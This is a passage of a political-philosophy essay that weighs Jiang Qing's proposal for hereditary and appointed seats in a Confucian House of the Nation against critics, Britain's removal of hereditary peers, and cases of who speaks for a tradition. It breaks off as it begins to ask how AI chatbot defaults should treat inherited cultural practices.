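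The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler has defended tradition without giving the dead any authority. In his 2010 essay "The Normativity of Tradition", he asks what reasons living people have to carry on a tradition. People who value something usually want it to outlast them, and a tradition lets many generations look after it together. Taking part can also give people a sense of belonging in time, much as a home gives them a sense of belonging in a place. Paine could agree with all of this, since these are reasons that living people have.

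On this view, the Kongs have good reason to keep sacrificing to Confucius, and Confucian parents have good reason to teach their children the classics. A government might reasonably help them. But a Chinese Christian who takes no part in the tradition does not have the same reasons to continue it, though she may respect it for her neighbours' sake.

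## Is seating people by descent an unjust privilege?

Even if Burke is right that the living owe something to the dead, it doesn't follow that the descendants of emperors should vote on laws. Jiang writes that the House of the Nation would be formed by "heredity and appointment". Xiao Qiang (2017), a magazine editor, quotes this phrase in *当代大陆新儒家批判* ("A critique of the contemporary mainland New Confucians") and calls the proposal a copy of *chushen lun* (出身论), the theory that family origin determines a person's worth.

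Sorting people by descent has a bad history in China. Early in the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards chanted that a hero's son was a good man and a reactionary's son a bastard, and young people from "bad" families lost places at school and at work. Yu Luoke, a young worker in Beijing, attacked the doctrine in an essay called *Chushen lun*, and the state executed him in 1970. Jiang's plan is far milder, since it wouldn't punish anyone for their ancestry. But many older Chinese people remember when the government sorted them this way, and their experience is also part of the country's history.

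### Seats closed by birth

With enough work and luck, a farmer's child can become a professor of Chinese history or an ambassador, and so qualify for the House of the Nation, but she cannot become a descendant of the Tang emperors. Only four of the fourteen kinds of member qualify by ancestry, but their votes would count as much as anyone else's. Those votes could also matter a great deal. Xiao reports that Jiang divides bills into "weak" ones, which must pass two of the three chambers, and "strong" ones, which must pass all three and which the House of the Nation could therefore veto.

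Jiang could point out that everyone could still vote for the House of the People. That reduces the inequality, but people without famous ancestors could ask why others should have an extra route into parliament.

Some democracies reserve seats by ancestry, and many people think they are right to. New Zealand has had Māori seats since 1867, and India reserves constituencies for candidates from the castes and tribes that suffered most under the old social order. So a rule that mentions descent is not always unjust. But Māori voters elect the Māori members, and all voters in a reserved Indian constituency choose among its candidates. These seats also protect groups that others had kept out of power and that have interests of their own to defend. The descendants of emperors are not such a group, because they have no common grievance and their ancestors held power.

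The plan could also be unfair to women. The dukedom passed through sons, and the Kong family first listed women as descendants in 2009, in the fifth edition of its genealogy. Jiang's word for the members, *houyi* (后裔, "descendants"), does not settle whether a daughter's children would count. If they did not, a woman might sit in the house but, unlike her brother, could not pass her eligibility to her children. Not all of Jiang Qing's sympathisers might want to change this. Zeng Yi, a younger scholar of the *Gongyang* school, wants to rebuild traditional social hierarchy, including that of men over women, according to Dongxian Jiang (2021), in *Defending Constitutional Democracy on Confucian Terms*. But Zeng shows no great enthusiasm for Jiang Qing's institutions.

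A constitution could easily treat women more fairly by counting daughters' children, but many more people would then qualify, and descent would be less of a distinction.

### Would descendants be any good at it?

Xiao asks why Confucius's descendants should still be superior thousands of years later, even if the fertilised egg that became Confucius had gathered all the finest essence of heaven and earth. He adds that the descendants of sages, rulers and martyrs are bound to include some villains. Genetics supports his doubt about inherited superiority, because after 78 steps from father to son, the Y chromosome is the only part of Confucius's DNA that the present heir could be sure of having.

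However, Jiang's case for inheritance is about the continuity of the state, and it does not require talent to run in families. In the passage that Xiao quotes, he also makes some allowance for a weak heir by letting the heir send a deputy to preside over the house. A deputy could take over the debates, but the heir's judgement would still matter if he chose the members.

Bell's remedy for a weak heir is to choose on merit from a random group of Confucius's descendants. Suppose ability is spread among these descendants as it is among everyone else, and the judges can recognise it. A single heir picked by birth would on average be in the middle of the population. The best of *n* descendants drawn at random would on average rank above *n*/(*n* + 1) of the population, or about 95 percent for a group of 20. Even a small group would therefore deal with most of the worry about competence, if the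 judges were honest.

Bell proposes this method for the monarch, not for the members of the house. The members need it less because the pool of descendants is large enough that an heir with good judgement could fill the seats with able people. A chamber of descendants therefore need not be incompetent.

Once someone is choosing members on merit, requiring descent can only reduce the number of candidates. The best historian among the descendants of the Song emperors may be very good, but she cannot be better than the best historian in China. Jiang therefore needs a reason other than merit to prefer descendants.

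### Wang's charge of elitism

Wang objects to the whole constitution, not only the hereditary seats, as "Ru-scholar elitism". He says it assumes that China and the West are not already elitist enough, and that only an elite can understand good government and represent heaven and earth.

Wang disputes the first assumption with figures on who holds office. Workers and farmers made up 51.1 percent of the deputies to China's National People's Congress in 1975, but only 18.46 percent in 2003. In the United States in the early 2000s, at least 123 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives and 50 of the 100 senators were millionaires. Wang also cites the political scientist Larry Bartels, who studied three Congresses and found that senators' votes followed the opinions of high earners most closely and went, if anything, against those of the poor. The Chinese figures show who sat in the Congress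 rather than who had power, since Mao and a few colleagues made the important decisions in 1975. But they suggest that another chamber for the well connected would add to an existing imbalance.

Wang traces the second assumption to a belief that he doubts any argument could change. Jiang said in an interview that people differ greatly in actual virtue, from sages to ordinary people, and that this difference matters for who should rule. Jiang replied to Wang that every society has an elite and can only choose which kind. He wants "an elitism of knowledge and ability, not of money or wealth", and expects virtuous scholar-officials to stand up to the rich on behalf of the masses. He added that few Maoists would really want Professor Wang to work on an assembly line in Dongguan while a worker from the factory gave his lectures in Hong Kong.

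This is a fair defense of the House of Ru, whose members would have to pass an examination and a trial period in office. It does not justify the hereditary seats, because descent is neither knowledge nor ability. If virtue varies between people and matters for government as much as Jiang believes, he has all the more reason to examine each person instead of seating some by descent.

### Bai's chamber without ancestors

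Bai Tongdong, one of the critics in Jiang Qing's book, shares some of Jiang's doubts about democracy but would not give anyone a seat by birth. In his "Confucian hybrid regime", as Dongxian Jiang summarises it, voters would elect the lower house by one person, one vote, and members of an upper house would qualify by examination, expertise, and performance reviews, including reviews by their peers. Bai would also keep the rule of law and strong protection for free speech. Joseph Chan has proposed a similar second chamber.

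Bai explained the principle in a September 2026 interview with MO* Magazine, *‘A dose of Confucianism can protect the rule of law from populism’*. On his reading of Mencius, anyone can become an ideal human being, so people are equal in potential, but only a few realise that potential. On this view, the state should do everything it can to help the rest, and until they succeed, those who have realised their potential should have more say.

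People who believe in political equality will still object. According to Wang, Bai thinks that most people, including engineers, doctors and teachers, lack the time, energy, interest or ability to help run a country. Wang answers that if people lack the opportunity, the state should create it rather than hand power to an elite. Examinations would also favour children whose parents could pay for tutors. But a poor girl who passed would get a seat in Bai's upper house, which she could never do if seats were assigned by descent.

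Jiang could object that Bai has replaced the House of Ru and left history and culture with no chamber. That may be a loss for someone who accepts the legitimacy of earth. But Jiang could avoid most of that loss without hereditary seats, by keeping the historians, religious representatives and other members on his list and removing the four kinds of descendant. To justify seats for descendants, he has to show that they can represent the past in a way that a historian cannot.

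### Can a descendant speak for an ancestor?

A member of parliament usually represents people because they authorised her to act for them and can punish her if she does it badly. A descendant of the Ming emperors has neither connection with the emperors she is supposed to represent, because they are dead and cannot appoint or remove her. Only the heir of Confucius could reward or punish her, and he may do so according to his own opinions.

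Representation does not always require authorisation, since a guardian can represent a baby who never chose him. But a court can remove a guardian who neglects the child, and it has a fairly good idea of what babies need. It is much harder to say what the Ming emperors need, or what they would have thought about modern policies such as pensions. A historian who has read their edicts would be a better guide than a distant descendant who has not.

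A person's ancestors may also have opposed one another. The Song court executed the general Yue Fei in 1142, and later generations honoured him as a model of loyalty. Someone alive today could easily descend both from Yue Fei and from the imperial family that had him killed. She would qualify twice for the House of the Nation, but she could not tell from her ancestry which side to take in a debate about the duty to obey orders.

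In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished standing for something from acting for it. A flag or a king can stand for a nation without making any decisions. A descendant of Yue Fei might stand for him quite well at a ceremony, where people want to see a living link with someone they admire. Voting on a bill is acting for others, and descent does much less to qualify someone for that.

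Another mainland Confucian, Kang Xiaoguang, has suggested a way to represent the dead without seating their descendants. Xiao quotes him as saying that sovereignty belongs to the whole Chinese nation, including its dead and unborn members as well as the living. Kang would treat history and culture as the will of the ancestors and write them into the constitution as principles. Someone would still have to interpret these principles, but lawyers and historians from any family could debate their meaning.

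Xiao thinks even this gives the dead too much. He says living people already carry their country's morality, history and culture, so there is no need to invent other carriers to constrain them. This is a good point about a language or a festival, which survives because people keep it going, but it is less convincing about things the living have forgotten or would rather forget, such as a famine. Preserving the memory of those things takes archives and honest historians, though, and a famous family may have its own reasons for wanting them forgotten.

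### The Confucian case against hereditary office

Jiang might dismiss all these objections as liberal, but he would find it harder to dismiss the *Gongyang Commentary*, on which he bases his theory. Under the year 720 BC, the *Annals* records the death of a minister at the Zhou court by his clan name, Yin, without his personal name. The commentator explains the omission: "It criticises hereditary ministers. Hereditary ministers are contrary to ritual" (譏世卿。世卿，非禮也). He repeats the judgment under 599 BC, about the Cui clan in the state of Qi.

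He Xiu, the Later Han commentator, gave the reasons. He wrote that rulers should choose officials of every rank for their worth, and that when a family holds high office for generations, so many people owe it favors that a bad member can take over the ruler's authority. His examples were the same two clans: the Yin, who backed a rival claimant to the Zhou throne, and the Cui, whose head had his ruler killed in 548 BC.

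Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, went further. Bell reports that Jiang credits him with developing political Confucianism. Xunzi wrote that descendants of kings, dukes and high officers who "cannot keep to ritual and right" should be "returned to the common people" (歸之庶人), and that commoners' descendants who studied and behaved well should become ministers. In another chapter he described how a disordered age chooses its officials: "If an ancestor was once worthy, the descendants are sure to be eminent". He complained that they keep their rank even if they behave like the worst tyrants in history. His complaint comes uncomfortably close to describing seats for the descendants of sages.

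Jiang can reply that the members of his house would not be ministers and that their seats would not pass automatically from parent to child, since the heir who leads the house would choose them from among many descendants. But the chamber would have real power, because it would help make laws and the chief executive would need its approval. He Xiu's warning was about families that hold power for a long time, and the leadership of the house, at least, would be strictly hereditary.

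The *Gongyang Commentary* also contains a passage that Jiang could cite in his favour. Under 522 BC, the commentator says that a gentleman's hatred of evil stops with the evildoer, while his approval of good "extends to sons and grandsons" (善善及子孫). He is explaining why the chronicler of the *Annals* avoided saying outright that a nobleman of the state of Cao had rebelled. The nobleman was descended from a prince who had given up his claim to rule, and the chronicler spared him out of respect for that ancestor. So descent from a good man does count for something in Jiang's tradition, though in this case it gained the rebel only tactful wording, not an office.

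The same commentary accepts inheritance for rulers. Among the sons of a ruler's principal wife, it says, the eldest should succeed, "not the worthiest" (不以賢). This rule helps prevent disputes, because everyone can see who is eldest, whereas brothers may fight over who is worthiest. The *Gongyang* tradition therefore supports a hereditary throne and appointment to office by merit. Jiang can use it to defend his monarch, but it counts against his hereditary seats.

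### What inheritance can show

Jiang's main defence of heredity leads to the same division. He says that "inheritance alone bears the hallmarks of status and tradition" that the continuity of the state requires. Bell reports this as part of the argument for a symbolic monarch, where it has some force. A family that holds one position for centuries does make a state look old. If the monarch only signs treaties and opens exhibitions, his subjects lose little when they can't compete for the job.

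Descent is not the only way to express continuity. An office can also express it when each holder takes over from the last by a settled procedure, whether or not they are related. Catholics trace the papacy back to Saint Peter, for example, though cardinals elect the pope.

The argument works badly for a chamber. The heir might appoint a descendant of the Tang emperors this year and later replace her with a descendant of a Song poet, so no seat would stay in one family line. Visitors would see a changing group of people whose ancestors they would have to look up. Members would be privileged by birth without giving the state the visible continuity that was supposed to justify the privilege. The argument also works badly for the monarch's power to appoint them. People can see an ancient lineage at a coronation, but it does not show that the monarch knows whom to put in parliament.

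### Britain removes its hereditary peers

Britain has recently had to decide whether birth should still qualify anyone to make laws. For centuries most members of the House of Lords, the upper house, had inherited their seats. In 1999 Parliament removed most of the hereditary peers but let 92 stay as a compromise. Two of these held hereditary ceremonial offices, and by-elections replaced any of the other 90 who died or retired. Westminster Brief's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2026) reproduces the final debate, in which one peer recalled a 2016 by-election with seven candidates and three voters, all of whom voted for the winner.

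The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* received royal assent on 18 March and ended the remaining hereditary peers' right to sit when the parliamentary session closed on 29 April.

The government's case was mostly about equality. Baroness Smith, who led for the government in the Lords, said that Parliament should not reserve seats "purely because of the family a Peer was born into", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Second Reading* (2024). Ministers said they were not criticising individual peers' work. In the debates over the 1999 reform, recorded in UK Parliament's *House of Lords Bill*, a supporter had said that membership must be "a privilege to be won, not a right to inherit and enjoy". The hereditary peers also illustrated the problem with male descent, since all those still sitting by 2024 were men.

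Few opponents defended inheritance itself. Lord True, the Conservative leader in the Lords, accepted that nobody new should inherit a seat and asked only that the sitting hereditary members be allowed to stay. He argued that they worked hard, while many life peers, whose titles end when they die, hardly turned up. He had a point about attendance. According to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026), 140 members attended less than 20 percent of the time between mid-May and mid-September, after the hereditary peers had gone. A committee had proposed in July that such members should lose their seats. But poor attendance is a reason to remove the absentees, and it doesn't show that birth is a good way to choose their replacements.

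Lord True also appealed to history, crediting hereditary peers with Magna Carta, the abolition of the slave trade and the Reform Act of 1832. Burke would have asked for this kind of evidence, but it is selective. The Lords had rejected the previous reform bill in 1831, and gave way only after the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them. A departing hereditary peer came closer to Jiang's argument when he called himself and his colleagues an "essential, ancient thread" in the constitution. He did not want a life peerage as compensation, and thought life peerages should go to people from more varied backgrounds.

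Others did return, as life peers. Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026), updated in November, reports that the government announced life peerages for 26 hereditary peers in May, after giving them to three others in December 2025. The deal over these peerages had helped to get the bill through. These members now sit because a government chose them, and their children will not inherit the seats.

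Removing the hereditary peers has not made the Lords democratic, and a parliament without hereditary seats can still be full of privileged people. Cowan (2026), in *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time*, welcomes the reform on behalf of the Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group, but complains that prime ministers still decide who gets many of the seats. Macartney (2026), in *From aristocracy to ‘assetocracy’*, examines the wealth and interests of the life peers and asks how far the reform has changed who holds power.

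Jiang's plan would be unusual even compared with the old House of Lords. In 2024, only Britain and Lesotho had chambers made up of appointed and hereditary members with none elected, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *House of Lords Hereditary Peers Bill 2024 Second Reading* (2024). Lesotho's Senate seats 22 principal chiefs and 11 nominated members. The chiefs at least have districts whose people can bring them complaints, but a descendant of a Tang emperor would have no subjects to answer to.

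The best British argument for hereditary peers was that they owed their places to nobody. Lord True warned that without them the government would have ever more control over who sat in the Lords. A member who inherits a seat can vote against the prime minister without worrying about reappointment. Jiang cannot use this argument, because the members of his house would need the heir's favour as well as the right ancestors, and so would lack the independence that inherited seats sometimes gave British peers.

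Some peers feared that removing the hereditary peers would put the monarchy at risk next. In Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill Debate*, a peer who had worked at 10 Downing Street in 1999 replied that Parliament removed 667 hereditary peers that year and the monarchy came to no harm, because the monarch keeps out of party politics. Britain has also kept the hereditary offices of Earl Marshal and Lord Great Chamberlain, whose holders have duties at state occasions. They lost their automatic seats, but Baroness Smith confirmed that they did not need them to do their jobs. China could separate ceremony from lawmaking in the same way, but not while its monarch led one chamber of parliament and chose the members. Anyone who wanted to remove the descendants from Jiang's house would first have to take away the head of state's power to choose them.

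## Who may speak for a tradition?

Even if Jiang removed the descendants from the chamber, and even if he is right that a country's inherited culture should influence its laws, living people would still have to speak for that culture, and they disagree about what it requires. In Jiang's plan, the heir of Confucius decides who speaks for it by choosing the members of the house. Wang Shaoguang thinks the people who live by a tradition every day should help define it.

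### The classics and the village

Wang notes that "culture" is hard to define; in 1952 two anthropologists collected 164 definitions. He takes Jiang to mean the values that a society hands down, and distinguishes two ways of handing them down, using terms from Robert Redfield, an American anthropologist who studied peasant societies. The great tradition is what educated people record in the classics and teach. The little tradition is what ordinary people practise in daily life and pass on by word of mouth. Wang thinks both are alive and keep changing each other.

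The sea goddess Mazu is a good example. According to legend, she was a young woman on the Fujian coast in the tenth century. Local people began to worship her, and from the twelfth century emperors gave her titles, eventually including Empress of Heaven. The anthropologist James Watson studied her temples in and around Hong Kong for his essay "Standardizing the Gods" (1985), and found that people honoured her for different reasons. To officials and landowners she stood for civilised order, while fishing families wanted calm seas. The House of the Nation could not choose someone to speak for this tradition by descent, because in the legend Mazu died unmarried. A professor of Chinese history could tell the House about the imperial titles, but the fishing families would know more about the rest of the tradition.

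Wang accuses Jiang of treating tradition as a "heavenly book" (天书) that the sages finished long ago and that only experts who know the code can read. If the tradition is still changing, and much of it was never in a book, then scholars should not be the only ones who interpret it.

Jiang could reply that ordinary people already have the House of the People. But that house represents what voters want, and Jiang leaves the question of what the culture requires to a different house. Bell reports that Jiang did praise Yu Dan's best-selling book on the *Analects* for reaching a mass audience, though he disliked its unpolitical reading. But learning about the tradition from a book doesn't give people the say in its meaning that Wang wants them to have.

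A better reply is that interpretation takes skill, and someone who can't read classical Chinese can't explain the *Gongyang Commentary*. But knowing a text is different from knowing how people live by it. A man might work in Shenzhen while his mother, who has dementia, lives in a village in Hunan. Under the classics, he has a duty to look after her. Families in his position know more than most professors about what that duty now involves, and some have made arrangements that no classic describes, such as paying a sister to stay in the village.

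The experts don't agree either. Jiang treats the Confucianism of self-cultivation and the Confucianism of institutions as equally important. Li Minghui answers that for Confucius humaneness came first and gave ritual its meaning, so later generations could add or drop rites as times changed. Whoever chose the scholars for the House of the Nation would largely decide which view of the tradition it represented.

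Wang also uses Jiang's own account of Confucian history against him. Jiang complains that one kind of Confucianism gave up criticising rulers and became their tool. Wang adds that for some 1,300 years ambitious men studied the classics because the examinations led to office. He asks who is qualified to tell true scholars from false ones if so many went wrong for so long. Jiang would use the *Gongyang* school as his standard, but other Confucians dispute it.

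### Wang's rival reading

Jiang rejects the idea of a global ethic and wants China to follow its own. Wang says that Confucianism is only one of China's native ethical traditions, so by the same reasoning, giving it a monopoly would be a "Confucian-centrism" no better than Western-centrism.

In Wang's own version of the three legitimacies, "Chinese socialist democracy", the place of earth is filled by Chinese civilisation as a whole, which he describes as repeatedly throwing out the old and setting up the new. Socialism has the place of heaven, but Wang also says China has been working it out, first with one foot and then with the other, for sixty years. The socialist decades are therefore part of China's inheritance. A woman who served her village as a "barefoot doctor" in the 1970s, with a few months' medical training, would be as good a witness to that inheritance as a descendant of the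 Tang emperors.

Wang is surely right that China's history did not stop in 1911. Jiang can leave the People's Republic out only by deciding beforehand which parts of the past count. But Wang's wider definition includes people who remember the same decades differently. The barefoot doctor may be proud of her work, while her neighbour may have lost two children in the famine. Wang doesn't explain how either of them would take part in interpreting the culture. He proposes drawing lots, public deliberation and electronic participation for politics in general, and a government could use these here too. For instance, villagers chosen by lot could discuss whether to keep an ancestral hall, with a historian to advise them.

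Some critics doubt that thinkers like Wang would give the public that much freedom. In a 2020 survey of Chinese statist thought, Sang He lists Wang and Gan Yang among its leading figures. Gan has revived the old phrase *tong santong*, "linking the three lines", which originally referred to three dynasties, and applies it to the traditions of Confucius, Mao and Deng Xiaoping. Sang cites another critic, Chen Chun, who thinks the slogan suits the party-state well because it defends one-party rule, fits with Marxism and leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Gan includes nearly everybody's past in his tradition, but this doesn't give the public a part in interpreting it.

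### Could each religion choose its own members?

Bell proposes taking away the heir's veto and letting each religion choose its own members of the House of the Nation, so that Buddhist organisations would pick the Buddhists and Daoist organisations the Daoists. The state could still give Confucianism extra support as "first among equals". His proposal would be a clear improvement, since a Buddhist member could vote against the heir without risking her seat.

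The amendment works best for organised religions. Kuo (2017), in *Religion and Nationalism in Chinese Societies*, uses the sociologist C. K. Yang's distinction between "institutional" religion, which has its own theology, worship and clergy, and "diffused" religion, which people practise through families, villages and other secular institutions. A woman who burns incense to Mazu, keeps her ancestors' tablets at home and hires a Daoist priest for a funeral may belong to no religious organisation. Worshippers at the mixed temples Bell points to could therefore end up with no members to represent them under his amendment. Temple committees might choose some, but a law would have to specify which committees could do so.

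Kuo describes religious freedom in China as limited to clergy, times and places the state has approved in advance. If these limits continued, Buddhist organisations would choose among people the government had already accepted.

In 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy, Gedhun Choekyi Nyima, as the reincarnation of the Panchen Lama, one of the highest figures in Tibetan Buddhism. The Chinese authorities took the boy away and installed another, Gyaincain Norbu, who later became a vice-president of the official Buddhist association. A rule that Tibetan Buddhists should choose their own representatives doesn't settle who may choose for them. Bell's amendment therefore needs religious freedom first. Jiang could accept this condition, since he says he wants religious freedom too.

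### Traditions as arguments

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes a more general version of Wang's complaint. In *After Virtue* (1981), he calls a living tradition "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", which is partly about what the tradition is for. Doctors in a hospital carry on a tradition of medicine while disagreeing about what good medicine is. If they stopped disagreeing, MacIntyre would suspect that the tradition was dying. He thought any tradition that became "Burkean", by which he meant that it prized stability over conflict, was dying. This is a little unfair to Burke, who expected each generation to make repairs, but the criticism applies quite well to the "heavenly book".

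Li Minghui cites MacIntyre for the idea that each of us is the bearer of some tradition. If so, a taxi driver in Chengdu carries part of China's, and Jiang needs a reason for leaving him out of the House of the Nation. MacIntyre's view that people had to learn a practice before they could argue well about it could supply one, since a beginner at chess has no useful opinion on how masters should play. But the taxi driver already has experience of being a son and of sweeping his grandparents' graves. MacIntyre also compared dying for a modern nation-state to being asked to die for the telephone company, and he had no faith in the state as the guardian of a tradition.

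If MacIntyre is right that a tradition is an argument, someone who speaks honestly for it has to report more than one side, as a fair historian of Confucianism would explain both Jiang Qing's views and Li Minghui's. A union negotiator, by contrast, can put forward one position because the members have agreed on it. A historian can present several sides in a lecture, but a legislator eventually has to vote yes or no. This is a reason to let people who speak for a tradition give evidence to a parliament, and perhaps delay its decisions, rather than vote in the tradition's name.

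### How old is the tradition, and whose is it?

A tradition is sometimes younger than its spokesmen suggest. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, who edited *The Invention of Tradition* (1983) with Terence Ranger, studied practices that people had created fairly recently to suggest a link with a suitable past. In one chapter, Hugh Trevor-Roper argues that an English ironmaster designed the modern kilt in the eighteenth century and that the system of clan tartans came later. Hobsbawm did not think every tradition was invented. He wrote that "where the old ways are alive, traditions need be neither revived nor invented."

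Jiang openly says he is designing new institutions, so nobody can accuse him of forgery. An invented tradition, such as the Scottish kilt, may also be a good one. But defenders of a new practice can't argue as if it has been tested over centuries.

Ranger's chapter on colonial Africa is more worrying for anyone who wants to consult traditional authorities. British officials wanted to rule through custom, so they asked chiefs and elders what the customs were and then enforced the answers. Ranger argues that old men appealed to tradition to keep control over the young, men to keep control over women, and chiefs to keep control over their subjects. Flexible customs became fixed rules, often in the version that suited the people the officials had asked. Ranger later decided that "invention" was too strong a word, because it made Africans sound passive and the process sound quicker than it was,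 but this doesn't undermine his point that the rules often favored those the officials consulted.

The philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, makes a similar case in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997). She criticises cultural essentialism, which treats a culture as a self-contained set of values that all its members share. One of her examples is *sati*, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. Only some communities practised it, yet it came to stand for Indian tradition as a whole. Narayan draws on the historian Lata Mani, who studied the debates in British Bengal before the government banned *sati* in 1829. Officials anxious to respect Hindu custom asked Brahmin scholars to interpret the scriptures. Indian reformers and their opponents also argued largely from scripture, and hardly anyone asked the widows for their views.

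Narayan also noticed that people who defend a culture tend to be selective about what they call foreign. They may accept new machines and new kinds of business without comment, then denounce women's demands for equality as Western. Jiang is similarly selective. He would use parliaments, universal suffrage and university history departments, which all came to China from the West, but he treats popular sovereignty as an alien doctrine. He could answer that he borrows only what serves Confucian ends. That rule is reasonable, but it makes an institution's purpose matter more than its origin, so a Chinese feminist can argue that equality serves the Confucian end of humaneness.

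Taken too far, this criticism would imply that there is no culture to defend. A people can lose its language, and it would be absurd to tell them they had lost nothing because cultures always change. Narayan does not deny that cultures differ or that people have reason to value them. She wants anyone who generalises about a culture to check the history and find out which of its members would disagree.

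### The Communist Party's claim

Jiang's most powerful rival as a spokesman for Chinese tradition is the Communist Party. In June 2026 the state news agency Xinhua published an essay on cultural confidence for the party's 105th anniversary. The essay calls the Communists who won power in 1949 "faithful inheritors and promoters" of traditional culture as well as firm Marxists, repeating a claim from the party's 2011 communiqué. China's leader, Xi Jinping, made the same claim in 2014 at a conference for Confucius's 2,565th birthday, and People's Daily (2026) repeated it in August 2026 in a guide to his selected writings on culture.

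Some of Xi's remarks closely resemble Jiang's views. According to People's Daily, Xi holds that the country's heritage belongs to all future generations as well as to this one. Xinhua reports that Xi, as party secretary of Fuzhou in the 1990s, said that how a system treats history and culture is an important test of whether it is progressive or reactionary. Jiang applies a similar test, which the party fails.

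The party disagrees with Jiang about whether Marxism displaced the tradition. Xinhua cites a 1925 story by the writer Guo Moruo in which Marx visits Confucius in his temple and the two find that they want the same ideal society. It also describes Xi's 2004 visit to a shrine of the Yellow Emperor in Zhejiang, where he asked a young guide whether she believed in Marxism or in the culture of the Yellow Emperor. She hesitated, then said both, and Xi told her that was the right answer.

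The claim extends to the little tradition. In October 2026 the Beijing news site Qianlong praised the popularity of village songs and village galas, counted more than 40,000 new public cultural spaces, and noted that the current five-year plan includes a promise to support a "new mass art" for the internet age. In *Strange bedfellows*, Ng (2022) studied how Chinese officials use Confucianism and concluded that they probably draw on the folk kind, with Confucius mainly a symbol of national identity. If so, the party has noticed the ordinary people whom Wang says Jiang neglects, though it may be less interested in their opinions than in their festivals.

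The Communist Party's claim to speak for Chinese tradition has some basis, since the party has members in almost every village and runs the country's schools and museums. Its record is mixed at best. In 1966 Red Guards dug up graves in the Kong family's cemetery at Qufu, and in 2013 Xi paid a respectful visit to the family's mansion there. But a party can change its mind, and may come to value a tradition it once attacked.

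More seriously, the party would be judging itself. Zhang Guozuo, a professor at Hunan University, wrote in 2025 that traditional culture contains dross as well as treasure, so people have to argue about which parts are "fine". MacIntyre would agree, but people can only have that argument if they are free to disagree. People's Daily quotes Xi's 2018 instruction that the party must keep firm control of ideology and never let it slip. In a March 2026 article, Yuan Yinchuan and Wang Lingling of Wuhan University call the party's leadership over culture the "fundamental guarantee" of China's cultural identity.

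If being faithful to a culture helps give a government the right to rule, and the government decides what the culture is, it can't fail that test. Jiang's plan has a milder version of the same fault. The monarch's claim to office rests on the nation's history, and the monarch would choose the people who interpret that history for the legislature.

### Chiefs in Botswana and voters in the Arctic

Botswana gives traditional leaders a national body, the Ntlo ya Dikgosi, or House of Chiefs. Since a constitutional amendment in 2005, it has had up to 35 members. Eight seats go to the hereditary chiefs of the main Tswana tribes. The president appoints five members, and local leaders in the districts choose most of the others. The house is advisory. When a bill affects chiefs, customary courts, customary law or tribal property, the National Assembly must send it to the house and wait thirty days,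 but it can then pass the bill even if the chiefs object.

These chiefs have closer ties to the people they speak for than a descendant of a Tang emperor would have to any group. A chief traditionally hears the community's views in the *kgotla*, a public meeting, and according to a Tswana proverb, a chief is a chief through the people. The office can also change. In the early 2000s the Balete accepted a woman, Mosadi Seboko, as their paramount chief after she argued that custom should not exclude her.

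But the arrangement favoured the eight tribes that the British had recognised. The Wayeyi, a minority in the north-west, lived under the chief of another people, the Batawana. They had their own tradition, but no recognised chief to speak for it in the house. They challenged the chieftainship law, and in 2001 the High Court found that it discriminated against them. The 2005 amendment enlarged the house and removed the tribes' names from the constitution, though critics said it still gave the old eight an advantage.

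The Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia, elect representatives to speak for them. Norway, Sweden and Finland each have a Sámi parliament, which advises the national government and manages funds for language and culture. Norway's has 39 members and also appoints half the board that manages most of the land in Finnmark, the country's northernmost region. To vote in Norway, people must regard themselves as Sámi and have a link to the language, such as a great-grandparent who spoke it at home. Descent therefore helps determine who can vote, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a seat.

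Elections let the Sámi replace a spokesman they dislike. They can also give seats to opponents such as Norway's Progress Party, which has won seats in the Sámi parliament and wants to abolish it. Jiang might regard that as proof that elections can't protect a tradition, but the other members can answer the party in public, and Sámi voters can decide who has the better case.

Someone still has to decide who counts as Sámi. In 2015 Finland's Supreme Administrative Court ordered the country's Sámi parliament to put 93 people it had rejected on its electoral roll. Many Sámi feared that outsiders would in time outvote them. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that Finland's courts had violated Sámi rights by overriding the parliament's decisions without proper grounds. The rejected applicants also had a grievance, since some sincerely believed they were Sámi. China would face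 this problem on a far larger scale if it held elections for "Confucians", because most people who practise some Confucian customs have never had to say whether they belong.

### What to ask of a spokesman

None of these bodies is a model for China, but their successes and failures suggest some questions to ask of anyone who offers to speak for a tradition:

1. Did the people who live by the tradition choose this person, and can they choose someone else?
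2. Does the spokesman listen to people whom the tradition has treated badly, and to those who practise it without writing about it?
3. Will the spokesman admit that other members disagree, and report their views fairly?
4. Can outsiders check what the spokesman says about the past?
5. Is the spokesman independent of the government whose conduct the tradition is supposed to judge?
6. Can people who don't share the tradition refuse to let the spokesman speak for them?

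Few spokesmen would pass every test. A Sámi member of parliament does well on the first because voters can remove her, but she may know less history than a professor. A professor who publishes his sources does well on the fourth, though nobody elected him. A chief in Botswana may listen carefully in the *kgotla* and still leave a minority without a voice. The heir of Confucius would fail the first test. As head of state he would also have trouble with the fifth, which the party fails more clearly because it is the government.

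The more power a spokesman has, the stricter the tests should be. A guide at the Confucius temple in Qufu needs only to know the subject and be honest about it, since a visitor who disagrees can walk away. A body that can delay a law for thirty days should have to show that it listens to more than one group. Members of the House of the Nation could help pass laws that bind the taxi driver in Chengdu, the Muslim in Xinjiang and the woman with Mazu's picture on her wall, so all three should be able to vote those members out.

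## Do AI defaults owe deference to a society's inherited practices?

A woman writes to an AI chatbot in Chinese to ask whether she should put her father in a care home. He is 82, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter, and she works full time. She doesn't mention where she lives, what she believes or what her relatives expect. Some families would accuse a daughter who did this of abandoning her father, while others wouldn't think it odd. The chatbot has to answer without knowing which kind of family she has, and the company that made it has already influenced what it will say.

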